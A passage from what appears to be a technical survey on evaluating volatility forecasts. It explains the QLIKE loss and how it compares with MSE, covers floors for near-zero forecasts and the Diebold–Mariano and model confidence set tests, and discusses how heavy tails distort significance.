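When a proxy is very precise, a small bias may not matter for testing. *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data* (Li and Patton, 2017) gives conditions under which the error in a high-frequency proxy becomes negligible, so that standard tests of predictive accuracy are valid in large samples. The framework also covers targets such as correlations and the variance due to jumps, but it doesn't help researchers who have only daily returns.

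### Why no proxy-robust loss can cap the influence of a spike

MSE has already shown that a proxy-robust loss need not be outlier-resistant. Patton's formula leads to a stronger conclusion. The loss difference between two forecasts contains the term

[C(h₁) − C(h₂)]σ̂²

and since C always falls as h rises, the bracket is never zero unless the forecasts are equal. The difference therefore grows without limit as the proxy grows, and one sufficiently extreme day can outweigh any number of ordinary ones. A loss that capped this effect would no longer be linear in the proxy, and would reward something other than the mean.

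Within the class, a researcher can choose how large the bracket is on different days. Forecasters A and B from the earlier example predicted 1 and 1.5 on calm days and 9 and 12 on the day of the spike. Under MSE the bracket is 2(h₂ − h₁), which is 1 on the calm days and 6 on the spike, so each unit of the proxy counts six times as much on the spike. Under QLIKE it is 1/h₁ − 1/h₂, which falls from 0.33 to 0.028, so each unit counts only a twelfth as much. QLIKE reduces the weight on a spike only if the forecasts have already risen. If a spike arrives without warning, both forecasts are still low and the QLIKE bracket is at its largest.

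## What is QLIKE, how does it treat spikes, and where does it fail?

QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, scores a variance forecast by how probable it makes the observed return if returns follow a normal distribution. Write y for the return, which leaves r free for the ratio of proxy to forecast. A normal return with mean zero and variance h has the log density

−½ log(2π) − ½ log h − y²/(2h)

Multiplying by −2 turns this into a loss, and the constant log(2π) is the same for every forecast, so we can drop it. That leaves log h + y²/h. The first term penalises a high forecast and the second a low one. Any other proxy can take the place of the squared return, which gives the first common form of QLIKE:

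log h + σ̂²/h

A perfect forecast, h = σ̂², scores log σ̂² + 1 under this form. Subtracting that amount gives the second common form, which is zero for a perfect forecast and positive otherwise:

σ̂²/h − log(σ̂²/h) − 1 = r − log r − 1, where r = σ̂²/h

The formula is older than its use in finance. It is the one-asset case of the loss that Willard James and Charles Stein used for covariance matrices in 1961, and Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito used it in 1968 to compare the spectra of speech sounds. In a 1994 survey of ARCH models, Tim Bollerslev, Robert Engle and Daniel Nelson listed the loss implied by the Gaussian likelihood as a possible criterion for volatility forecasts. Hansen and Lunde included it under the name QLIKE in their comparison of 330 models.

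### Same ranking, different numbers

The two forms differ by log σ̂² + 1, which depends on the outcome and not on the forecast. It cancels when we compare two forecasts on the same day:

loss of h₁ − loss of h₂ = log(h₁/h₂) + σ̂²(1/h₁ − 1/h₂)

Both forms therefore give the same rankings and loss differences, but different average losses, and confusing the forms causes mistakes. *COMEX Copper Futures Volatility Forecasting* (2024) defines the loss as log h + σ̂²/h − 1 and states that it will be close to 0 when the forecast is close to the outcome. Under that definition, a perfect forecast scores log h, which is 0 only if the variance is 1. For a daily volatility of 1%, written as the decimal 0.01, the score is −9.2.

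Percentage improvements are also meaningless under the first form. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* reports a QLIKE of −8.5891 for its best model and −8.5785 for a plain HAR, and its column of relative scores shows 1.00 for every model in the comparison. The gap of 0.0106 is 0.12% of the best score. If the returns had been in per cent instead of decimals, every score would have been higher by log 10,000, or 9.21. The two scores would be 0.621 and 0.632, and the same gap would be 1.7% of the best score. Under the second form, the average doesn't depend on the units, so percentages at least have a fixed meaning. Yao and colleagues use the first form and Zhao and Qiao the second, so their QLIKE figures would not be comparable even if they had used the same data.

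### Why the returns need not be normal

Although the derivation starts from a normal distribution, the result does not need one. If the proxy is conditionally unbiased, the expected loss under the first form is

log h + σ²/h

and its slope with respect to h is (h − σ²)/h². The slope is negative when the forecast is below the true variance and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at h = σ². The calculation uses the mean of the proxy and nothing else about its distribution. This is why the name includes "quasi".

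Patton and Sheppard checked the result in their simulations. The best forecast under QLIKE was between 0.99 and 1.01 times the true expected variance for every price process and every proxy, including the two-factor model that produced large biases under other losses.

Losses derived from other distributions do not give the same protection. Because real returns have fat tails, we might derive a loss in the same way from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom. If the returns are in fact normal, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 15% above the true variance. *Proper-Score Observation-Driven Filters* (Livieri and Palmari, 2026) reports a larger error. It studies models that update a volatility estimate after each return by following the slope of a scoring rule. One such model assumes a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and uses a score that compares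 the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. When the returns actually have three degrees of freedom, the model's estimate settles at about 63% of the true variance.

QLIKE also works with heavier-tailed returns than MSE does, because its expected value is finite if returns have a finite variance. When returns follow a Student-t distribution with three or four degrees of freedom, every forecast has an infinite expected MSE against squared returns, but QLIKE still ranks the true variance first.

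### Small errors and large ones

To see how QLIKE treats errors of different sizes, write x for the log error, log(σ̂²/h). The second form becomes

eˣ − x − 1 = x²/2 + x³/6 + …

For small errors the first term dominates, so QLIKE is close to half the squared log error. A forecast 10% too high has a loss of about 0.0044, whether the day is calm or in a crisis. The cubic term is positive when the outcome exceeds the forecast and negative when it falls short, so QLIKE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same log error.

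The table compares forecasts that are too low and too high by the same factor. The outcome is 1 throughout, and a different value would change only the squared errors.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | QLIKE, too low | QLIKE, too high | Half the squared log error | Squared error, too low | Squared error, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0044 | 0.0045 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
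| 2 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 2.65 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.62 | 10.6 | 0.98 | 9,801 |

At a factor of 1.1, the two QLIKE columns are almost equal. At a factor of two, the low forecast's loss is 1.6 times the high one's, and at a factor of a hundred it is 26 times as large. For errors of the same ratio, squared error instead penalizes the high forecast more. The loss from a forecast that is too low is at most the square of the outcome, reached when the forecast is zero, while the loss from one that is too high has no limit.

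The slope explains why QLIKE penalizes high forecasts so mildly. Raising a forecast by 1% changes QLIKE by about 0.01 × (1 − r). When the forecast is already far too high, r is near zero and each further 1% adds only about 0.01. When it is far too low, r is large and each 1% increase lowers QLIKE by much more. Livieri and Palmari analyze a model that follows this slope when it updates its log variance. A large return can raise the model's estimate by any amount, but the estimate then falls at a roughly constant speed because each later return is small relative to it.

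QLIKE penalizes low forecasts more heavily than high ones, and it could not target the variance without this asymmetry. Squared error on logs penalizes a forecast of half the proxy as much as a forecast of double, and its best forecast is well below the true variance when the proxy is noisy. QLIKE's heavier penalty on low forecasts raises its best forecast to the proxy's mean. Because the two losses differ in this way, *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) warns that a procedure chosen for having the lowest squared log error on validation data need not have the lowest QLIKE.

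### The hundred days again

For a fixed forecast, QLIKE grows roughly in proportion to the outcome, while squared error grows roughly with the square of the outcome. If the forecast is 1 and the outcome rises from 25 to 50, QLIKE rises from 20.8 to 45.1 and squared error from 576 to 2,401.

Dividing by the forecast has the larger effect. In the earlier example, the variance was 1 on 99 days and 25 on the other day. A predicted 1 for the 99 days and 9 for the other day, while B predicted 1.5 and 12.

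| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| QLIKE on each calm day | 0 | 0.0721 |
| Total over 99 calm days | 0 | 7.14 |
| QLIKE on the spike | 0.756 | 0.349 |
| Average over 100 days | 0.0076 | 0.0749 |

Under QLIKE, A wins easily. The spike supplies about 5% of B's loss, compared with 87% under MSE. B still scores better than A on the day of the spike, but six calm days cancel that advantage, compared with 348 under MSE. B would lose if its calm-day forecasts were more than about 10% too high, whereas under MSE they would have to be more than 93% too high.

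The ranking is also steadier under QLIKE than under MSE when the proxy is noisy. If we score both forecasters against squared daily returns and returns are normal, A comes first under QLIKE in about nine samples out of ten. Under MSE, switching to this proxy made the ranking close to random.

Because QLIKE divides by the forecast, it can also be averaged across assets that differ greatly in volatility. Across the 21 shares and funds in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, the variance at the 95th percentile is about 128 times the variance at the 5th. If forecasts missed both by the same proportion, the MSE loss would be about 16,000 times as large for the higher variance, while the QLIKE loss would be the same for both. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) uses QLIKE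 partly for this reason, citing Brownlees, Engle and Kelly.

### Spikes that nobody forecast

QLIKE loses this advantage when neither forecaster sees the spike coming. Suppose A predicts 1 on all hundred days and B predicts 1.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 576 | 577 |
| Total QLIKE | 20.8 | 20.0 |

The spike now accounts for all of A's QLIKE loss and 64% of B's. B scores better on QLIKE, while MSE ranks A slightly ahead. With no warning of the spike, neither could have done better than to forecast the average variance of 1.24. A was 19% below that and B was 21% above it. The errors are nearly the same size, but QLIKE penalizes the high one less.

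The same thing happens after a large move. In the earlier example, after a fall of 5%, the RiskMetrics forecast was 2.44 and the 60-day window's forecast was 1.4. If the next day's squared return is 1, the window's QLIKE loss is lower by 0.25. If the price moves 5% again, the RiskMetrics loss is lower by 7.1, which offsets the window's advantage over 28 quiet days. Under MSE, it offset 25. When two forecasts are fixed in advance, QLIKE is no better than MSE at limiting the effect of a surprise on their comparison.

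### Forecasts near zero

QLIKE's worst weakness is its very large penalty for forecasts near zero, as the bottom row of the asymmetry table shows. A forecast of 0.01 against an outcome of 1 gives a loss of 94.4, about as much as 300 days of forecasting half the outcome. The same forecast would have little effect on MSE, since its squared error is 0.98.

One such forecast can decide a comparison. In Zhao and Qiao's study, the proposed model has an average one-day QLIKE of 0.353, against 0.367 for HAR, over 8,127 market-days. Adding a single loss of 94.4 to the better model would raise its average by about 0.012, which is most of the 0.014 gap between the two. The day itself would be ordinary, so a researcher who checks only crises would miss it.

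Linear models can go below zero altogether. Suppose a HAR model fitted on a short window has a negative coefficient on the monthly average:

forecast = 0.1 + 0.5 × (today's RV) + 0.4 × (5-day average) − 0.1 × (22-day average)

Two weeks after a burst of turbulence, today's realised variance might be 0.4 and the 5-day average 0.5, while the 22-day average is still 6. The forecast is then −0.1. If the outcome is 0.3, the squared error is 0.16, which gives no sign that the forecast is impossible. QLIKE is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. Models that forecast the log of variance and then exponentiate can't produce a negative forecast, though they can produce one very close to zero.

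### Floors and filters

The usual remedy is a floor, a minimum value that replaces any forecast below it. Although the floor rarely applies, its level matters a lot. The table shows the QLIKE of the earlier negative forecast under four different floors, with an outcome of 0.3 squared percentage points.

| Floor on the variance forecast | QLIKE that day | Added to a 1,000-day average |
|---|---|---|
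| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 25.6 | 0.026 |
| 0.0001 | 2,991 | 3.0 |
| 0.000001 | 299,986 | 300 |

In Brownlees and colleagues' data, the two best one-day models differed by 0.009. One negative forecast in a thousand days would barely affect a gap that size with the highest floor in the table, but would reverse it with a floor of 0.01. With either of the two lower floors, the average would depend almost entirely on that one day.

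Recent papers mostly set floors that keep the logarithm defined but are too low to limit the loss. Zhao and Qiao replace negative volatility forecasts from linear models with 0.0001 percentage points, a variance of 10⁻⁸, and apply the same minimum to every model and outcome when computing QLIKE. On a day when the S&P 500's volatility was at its average of 0.64%, a forecast at the floor would have a QLIKE loss of about 41 million. One such forecast would add roughly 5,000 to the average over all markets. Since none of the reported averages exceeds 0.7, the floor can't have applied on any ordinary test day. It therefore didn't affect the rankings, although readers have to work this out from the scores.

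A fixed floor also brings back the dependence on units that QLIKE avoids. A minimum variance of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a daily volatility of 0.1% if returns are decimals, and of 0.001% if they are percentages. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* avoids this by setting a separate floor for each asset, equal to one millionth of the median of its first 252 positive daily variances. The floor then scales with the asset's variance, but a forecast at the floor on a typical day would still produce a QLIKE loss of about a million.

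Patton's theory does not address this problem because it assumes that forecasts come from a bounded range that excludes zero. In practice the researcher has to choose that range, and the choice becomes part of the forecast. Lis and colleagues therefore list numerical safeguards among the things their conclusions depend on.

Some HAR studies use a filter instead of a floor. If a forecast lies outside the range of outcomes in the estimation window, the filter replaces it with the window's average. This works well for negative and near-zero forecasts, because the average is a sensible replacement, but it can do harm when a forecast is above the range. Suppose the highest variance in the window is 10 and the average is 1. As a crisis begins, a model predicts 15, and the outcome is 20. The QLIKE loss would have been 0.046, but the filter changes the forecast to 1 and raises the loss to 16. A filter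 that acts only on low forecasts avoids this problem. So does one that replaces high forecasts with the window's maximum, which would give a loss of 0.31 in this example.

### Days when the proxy is zero

A share's closing price is sometimes the same two days running, particularly if the share is cheap or seldom traded, and the squared return is then zero. The form r − log r − 1 becomes infinite for every forecast, so the difference between two forecasts' losses is undefined. The form log h + σ̂²/h reduces to log h, which is finite, and the difference between two forecasts' losses is log(h₁/h₂). *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* uses this second form to fit one of its models, so it can leave zero outcomes unchanged.

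Replacing zeros with a tiny positive number also preserves the ranking but inflates the average losses. With a replacement of 10⁻⁸ and a forecast of 1, the QLIKE loss for that day is 17.4. Two competing forecasts would both have a loss close to that, so the percentage difference between their average losses would look smaller than it is.

Deleting the zero days is worse, because it biases the proxy. If the true variance is 1 and the return is zero on 5% of days, the squared returns on the other days average 1.05, so the forecast with the lowest QLIKE on those days is also 1.05. Zhao and Qiao treat days on which the high equals the low as missing. This should matter little for large stock indices but could matter for a thinly traded share.

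### Forecasts that are absurdly high

QLIKE penalises high forecasts only mildly, so it can hide a failure that any user would notice. In *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility*, for example, four of the HAR models for ten stock indices use implied volatility as an extra predictor. On 16 March 2020 the VIX closed at 82.69, its highest close on record. This was far above anything in the window on which the models had last been fitted, which ended on 14 February. The models are linear in log variance, so the extreme input raised the log forecast sharply, and exponentiating it produced an enormous variance forecast for the next day.

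| Model | QLIKE | MSE relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Best network model | −8.5891 | 1.00 |
| HAR with implied volatility | −8.5831 | 17,139 |
| HAR with implied volatility and overnight returns | −8.5823 | 1,763,807 |
| Plain HAR | −8.5785 | 1.10 |

Both models with the runaway forecasts beat the plain HAR on QLIKE. A forecast a million times too high has a QLIKE loss of 12.8, about the same as a forecast that is one seventeenth of the outcome. Ten indices over 16 years give roughly 40,000 forecasts, so a single error of that size adds 0.0003 to the average.

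The ranking is defensible because implied volatility did improve the forecasts on most days. But a fund that set its positions by the forecast for 17 March would have sold almost everything, and a clearing house would have demanded impossibly high margins. Either the MSE or a plot of the forecasts would reveal the problem, but QLIKE alone would not.

### Volatilities in a formula for variances

Many studies forecast volatility instead of variance, and some researchers put those numbers straight into the QLIKE formula. The result is a different loss:

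σ̂/√h − log(σ̂/√h) − 1

By the earlier argument, this version's expected value is lowest when √h equals the mean of σ̂. The best variance forecast therefore has the same downward bias as under squared error on volatilities. It is 0.64 times the true variance when the proxy is the squared return and returns are normal. Someone who wants to forecast the mean of realised volatility can use this version, but it is not a score for variance forecasts and lacks QLIKE's robustness to proxy noise.

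The mistake also makes the losses smaller. A variance forecast of half the outcome has a loss of 0.307 under the correct formula but 0.068 under the mistaken one, and the loss for small errors falls to about a quarter of its correct value. A paper that makes this mistake will therefore appear to have much better forecasts than one that doesn't. Loose terminology makes the mistake hard to detect. The copper study, for example, calls its inputs "volatilities" but writes them with the symbol for variance.

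Zhao and Qiao avoid the error by squaring both the volatility forecast and the outcome first, but their squared forecasts still tend to be too low. A model trained by squared error on volatilities estimates the mean volatility, and the square of a mean is below the mean of the squares. The shortfall is the variance of volatility around its forecast. In their one-day forecasts that is about 0.16 squared percentage points, compared with an average variance of around 0.77 over the full sample, so the squared forecasts are probably about a fifth too low. A uniform shortfall of that size adds about 0.03 to QLIKE, more than twice the gap between the best model and HAR. All seven of the main models share this bias, which limits its effect on their ranking. A GARCH model that forecasts variance directly would not have it, and could score better for that reason alone.

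### Does QLIKE favour forecasts that are too high?

*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* states that QLIKE's asymmetry leads its rankings to "incorrectly favor positively biased forecasts". *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* makes the more careful claim that the loss tends to favour "positively biased forecasts over equally sized negative ones".

The claim is false if it is about the best forecast. Expected QLIKE is lowest when the forecast equals the true variance, so a forecaster who knows the variance does worse by reporting a higher number. If the true variance is 1 and the proxy is unbiased, forecasts that are 10% too high raise expected QLIKE by 0.0044 and forecasts that are 50% too high raise it by 0.072, however noisy the proxy is.

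When two forecasts are both wrong, QLIKE penalizes one that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. With a true variance of 1, a forecast of 0.5 has an excess loss of 0.307, while a forecast of 1.5 has an excess loss of only 0.072. A forecast 20% too low has about the same loss as one 27% too high, and a forecast 50% too low has about the same loss as one 146% too high. Whether such a ranking is incorrect depends on the user. A bank may well suffer more from holding too little capital against its positions than from holding too much, so it would want the asymmetry to run in this direction, though not necessarily to be this large. An option trader who sells whenever implied volatility exceeds the forecast has no obvious reason to want the asymmetry.

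The claim is also partly true in a third sense, because real forecasts are never exactly right. Suppose the true variance is always 1 and a model's forecasts are log-normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. QLIKE penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, so multiplying every forecast by 1.09 would reduce the expected QLIKE from 0.049 to 0.045, even though the forecasts would then be too high on average. Dividing every forecast by the same factor would reduce the expected MSE. Both gains disappear as the scatter in the forecasts shrinks.

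## How does the choice of loss affect whether a difference is statistically significant?

Good volatility models often have nearly the same average loss. The two best one-day models in Brownlees, Engle and Kelly's study differed by 0.009 in QLIKE, and a gap that small could be due to chance. A significance test compares the gap with how much it would vary from sample to sample. The loss function affects both the gap and its variability, so two forecasts can differ significantly under QLIKE but not under MSE.

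### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. It works with any loss function L and starts from the loss difference between two forecasts on each day:

dₜ = L(σ̂²ₜ, h₁ₜ) − L(σ̂²ₜ, h₂ₜ)

The average over T days, d̄, is negative if the first forecast had the lower loss. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (standard error of d̄)

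If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, and the loss differences have a finite variance and are only weakly dependent between distant days, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a long sample. It then falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so a value beyond those limits counts as significant at the 5% level.

If the days were independent, the standard error would be the standard deviation of dₜ divided by √T. Loss differences on nearby days are often correlated, however, so researchers replace the ordinary variance with a long-run variance:

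γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + … + w_qγ_q)

Here γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, γⱼ is the covariance between loss differences j days apart, and the weights w usually shrink as j rises. Dividing this quantity by T and taking the square root gives the standard error. If the correlation between loss differences is 0.5 one day apart and halves with each further day, the full long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. A statistic of 2.5 calculated as if the days were independent then falls to 1.4, which is not significant.

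Forecasts for longer horizons almost always have this problem. If a researcher forecasts the next five days' variance every day, consecutive forecasts share four days of outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that even ideal k-day forecasts can have errors that depend on each other up to k − 1 days apart.

Researchers must choose the number of lags, q, and conventions differ. For 1,000 days, Patton and Sheppard would use ten lags, the rule in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) gives six, and *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar) uses one.

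*Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* compares boosted regression trees with linear regression for forecasting five-day variance. Training on all past data instead of a rolling window reduced the trees' QLIKE disadvantage from 0.0878 to 0.0128, but this improvement was not statistically significant in tests that allowed for dependence over more lags.

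The earlier example of a hundred days with one spike shows how the loss function affects the test. Forecaster A was exactly right on the 99 calm days, while B was 50% too high on those days but slightly closer on the spike.

| | MSE | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss difference, A minus B | 0.62 | −0.067 |
| Standard error, treating days as independent | 0.87 | 0.0048 |
| DM statistic | 0.7 | −14 |

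B's lower MSE is far from significant, even though the spike produced a loss difference of 87. If one day's difference x outweighs all the others together, d̄ is about x/T and so is its standard error, so the statistic stays near 1 however large x is. Under QLIKE, the 99 calm days all favour A by the same amount and the spike barely raises the standard error. (A statistic of −14 is unrealistically large, because the example has a perfect proxy.)

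### Comparing many models

Testing every pair of models separately produces too many false discoveries. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average.

Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason developed the model confidence set for comparing several models at once. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the model with the worst relative performance and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when the test no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best model with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

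The set works like a confidence interval, so a large set means the data cannot identify the best model. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) points out that the procedure uses the same loss differences, divided by their standard errors, as the Diebold–Mariano test. A loss that makes the pairwise test unreliable will therefore make the set unreliable too.

### Why turbulent days dominate the standard error under MSE

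As shown earlier, noise in the proxy raises expected squared error in proportion to σ⁴ but raises expected QLIKE by the same amount at every level of volatility. Even a correct model's squared errors therefore cluster in turbulent periods, while its QLIKE losses do not cluster as long as the noise is independent from day to day.

The same holds for the difference between two forecasts. Write the proxy as σ²z, where z is random noise with a mean of 1. If a rival's forecasts are always 20% too high, the correct forecast's loss minus the rival's is

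MSE: σ⁴(0.4z − 0.44)
QLIKE: 0.167z − 0.182

The mean loss difference is negative under both MSE and QLIKE, so both favour the correct forecast. Every day counts equally under QLIKE, but under MSE the factor σ⁴ makes some days count hundreds of times as much as others, which raises the standard error relative to the mean.

A better proxy raises the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. The variance of a loss difference has two parts:

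Var(d) = Var(expected d, given the past) + E[variance of d due to noise in the proxy]

Holzmann and Klar prove that replacing one unbiased proxy with a less noisy one reduces the part of the loss difference's variance that comes from proxy noise and leaves the rest unchanged. For any proxy-robust loss, the loss difference is linear in the proxy, so the part due to noise is proportional to the variance of the proxy.

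We can estimate how many days the test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rival's 20% error. The estimates in the table assume normal returns, independent days and a normally distributed log variance with standard deviation s.

| Spread of log variance | MSE, squared returns | MSE, five-minute RV | QLIKE, squared returns | QLIKE, five-minute RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (constant variance) | 1,570 | 20 | 1,780 | 23 |
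| s = 0.5 | 4,280 | 68 | 1,780 | 23 |
| s = 1 | 86,000 | 1,520 | 1,780 | 23 |

When variance is constant, MSE needs slightly fewer days than QLIKE to show a significant difference. QLIKE's advantage here comes entirely from changes in the level of variance, and it becomes very large when s = 1. An s of 1 is probably not too high for the S&P 500 series described earlier, whose record variance was 96 times the median.

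These numbers are rough because the normal approximation is poor for very short samples and very heavy-tailed losses. Volatility clustering would further increase the number of days needed with MSE. The calculation also assumes that the rival makes the same proportional error in all conditions. If two models differed only in turbulent periods, MSE's extra weight on those periods could make the difference easier to detect.

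### What simulations and market data show

Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,500 days of returns from a GARCH(1,1) process. They fitted four models on rolling windows of 500 days, which gave 1,000 forecasts from each. One model was GARCH(1,1), which matched the process, and the other three were ARCH models with one, two and seven lags of the squared return. In the table, positive statistics favour the model named first.

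| Comparison | MSE, squared returns | MSE, realised variance | QLIKE, realised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(1) | 0.79 | 3.98 | 5.59 |
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(2) | 1.01 | 3.92 | 5.52 |
| GARCH(1,1) against ARCH(7) | 0.98 | 3.51 | 4.39 |
| ARCH(7) against ARCH(1) | −0.19 | 2.47 | 3.64 |
| ARCH(7) against ARCH(2) | 0.15 | 2.35 | 3.49 |

With MSE as the loss and squared returns as the volatility proxy, a test on 1,000 forecasts found no significant difference between the correct model and one that uses only yesterday's return. Replacing the proxy made every comparison significant at the 5% level, and replacing MSE as well made them all significant at the 1% level.

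One simulated history might be unusual, so Holzmann and Klar repeated the exercise 500 times and averaged the statistics. Under QLIKE with squared returns, ARCH(1) and ARCH(2) were significantly worse than GARCH(1,1) at the 10% level but not at 5%, and ARCH(7) was not significantly worse. With realised variance, all three were significantly worse at the 1% level. MSE again gave fewer significant results than QLIKE. Half-hour returns gave somewhat smaller statistics than five-minute ones but led to similar conclusions.

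The improvement was smaller when intraday returns were skewed and heavy-tailed. In that version, each intraday return had a kurtosis of about 270, compared with 5.7 for the daily return. The statistics fell more for realised variance than for squared returns. Realised variance is a much less precise proxy when a few large intraday moves make up most of the sum.

Holzmann and Klar then used hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from May 2018 to October 2021. For Bitcoin, MSE gave similar results with squared daily returns and the sum of squared hourly returns. With squared daily returns, component GARCH (a version with separate long-run and short-run variance) significantly beat only ARCH(1). Under QLIKE, the hourly proxy made the test much more powerful, and the GARCH-type models beat the ARCH models. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a better proxy could not remove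 the variation in σ⁴, and 841 daily forecasts would be too few for MSE at s = 1.

QLIKE had a similar advantage for Ethereum, but for Ripple the test had more power under MSE. The authors call this somewhat surprising and say that no theory seems to explain why QLIKE usually has more power. The calculation above gives one likely reason, and it also suggests that QLIKE may not have more power when models differ mainly on turbulent days.

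Patton and Sheppard tested more of the proxy-robust family, in which a parameter b determines how much weight an error gets at each forecast level. They simulated returns from

σ²ₜ = 0.05 + 0.85σ²ₜ₋₁ + 0.10r²ₜ₋₁

for samples of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 days. One forecast was the true variance multiplied by random noise with a standard deviation of 6%. The other came from a GARCH model with the right average variance but possibly the wrong persistence, α + β, multiplied by separate noise of the same size. Persistence ranged from 0.80 to 1, and at the true value of 0.95 the two forecasts were equally accurate.

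The table shows how often a 5% test found a significant difference at that value when none existed. It uses squared returns as the proxy, and the results for realised variance were within one percentage point of these.

| b | 100 days | 250 days | 500 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| −3 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| −2 (QLIKE) | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| −1 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
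| 0 (MSE) | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Most rejection rates are close to 5%, but the test rejects too rarely when b = 2. After adjusting for these differences, Patton and Sheppard found that power peaked near b = −2 in every case except the shortest sample with squared returns. Power fell sharply as b rose towards 2. The proxy mattered even more than the loss. With squared returns, power averaged over all levels of persistence stayed below 0.3 even with 1,000 days, but with half-hour realised variance it exceeded 0.8.

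### More than eight finite moments

The normal approximation behind the test needs loss differences with a finite variance. Under MSE, the loss difference includes the squared return multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts. That gap depends on past squared returns, so the difference is of the fourth degree in returns and its variance is of the eighth. Patton and Sheppard report Patton's condition that, for a test using MSE and squared returns, the expected value of |r| raised to a power slightly above eight must be finite. For the loss with b = 2, the same reasoning gives a power of sixteen.

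Under QLIKE, the difference in loss between forecasts h₁ and h₂ includes the squared return multiplied by 1/h₁ − 1/h₂. A GARCH forecast can't fall below a positive minimum, so this factor is bounded, and it is enough for the return to have slightly more than four finite moments. If the forecasts also move in proportion to the true variance, this condition applies only to the standardised return r/σ, which has much thinner tails than the return.

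Patton and Sheppard count their simulation among the realistic cases in which tests with b of 0 or above are unreliable, but for MSE it is a borderline case. A GARCH process with normal shocks has a finite eighth moment if the expected value of (αε² + β)⁴ is below 1, and in their design it is 0.96. The tenth moment is infinite, so the test with b = 2 is clearly unreliable. Raising β from 0.85 to 0.89, a plausible value for daily returns, would make even the fourth moment infinite.

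Real returns may have still heavier tails. A distribution has tail index κ if the probability of a value above x shrinks roughly like x^(−κ), and its moments are finite only for powers below κ. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues argued in 2006 that stock returns have a tail index of about 3. Squaring a variable halves its index, so, as Frederiksen and colleagues note, realised variance would have an index of 3/2 and its squared forecast errors an index of 3/4. An index below 1 makes the expected squared error infinite, so the hypothesis that two forecasts have equal expected MSE may be meaningless.

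Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, estimated tail indices for the loss differences from two published comparisons of variance forecasts, one of them by Hansen and Lunde. The estimates were mostly around or below 2, so they gave no evidence that the loss differences had finite variance. Such estimates are imprecise because they rely on a few extreme days, but a researcher who uses the standard test is assuming that the variance is finite.

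### When heavy tails create false discoveries

Heavy tails do not always produce false discoveries. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated loss differences with infinite variance and a true mean of zero, and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected equal accuracy. In the asymmetric version, 90% of the extreme shocks had the same sign.

| Tail index | Symmetric, 1,000 days | Lopsided, 1,000 days | Lopsided, 100,000 days |
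|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The test rejects a true hypothesis roughly 5% of the time when the tails are symmetric, but it can do so most of the time when they are lopsided. Using a hundred times as much data barely lowers that rate.

One volatility forecast can easily do slightly better than another on most days and much worse on rare ones. In the earlier example, where each day had an independent 1% chance of a spike, A beat B in the 37% of hundred-day samples that contained no spikes, although B has the lower expected MSE. In those samples the loss difference is constant, so its standard error is zero and the test statistic is infinite in A's favour. B's lead can be significant only in samples with at least five spikes, which occur about once in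 300. A significant result therefore favours the wrong forecaster about a hundred times as often as the right one.

*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a general result about these errors for interval forecasts, where the narrower interval scores better until an outcome falls outside it. If such a miss has probability p, the Diebold–Mariano test on T observations can declare the wrong forecast better with probability at least (1 − p)ᵀ. For p = 1% and T = 100, that is again 37%. No other test can solve this, because any test that controls these errors has almost no power when a sample is likely to contain no misses.

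With more data, researchers can replace the limits of ±1.96 with limits estimated from the sample. Frederiksen and colleagues do this by subsampling. They calculate the statistic on every block of about 1.5√T consecutive days, which is 47 days for a sample of 1,000. The middle 95% of the block statistics is the acceptance range for the full-sample statistic. This range can be lopsided, and the method doesn't require estimating the long-run variance or the tail index.

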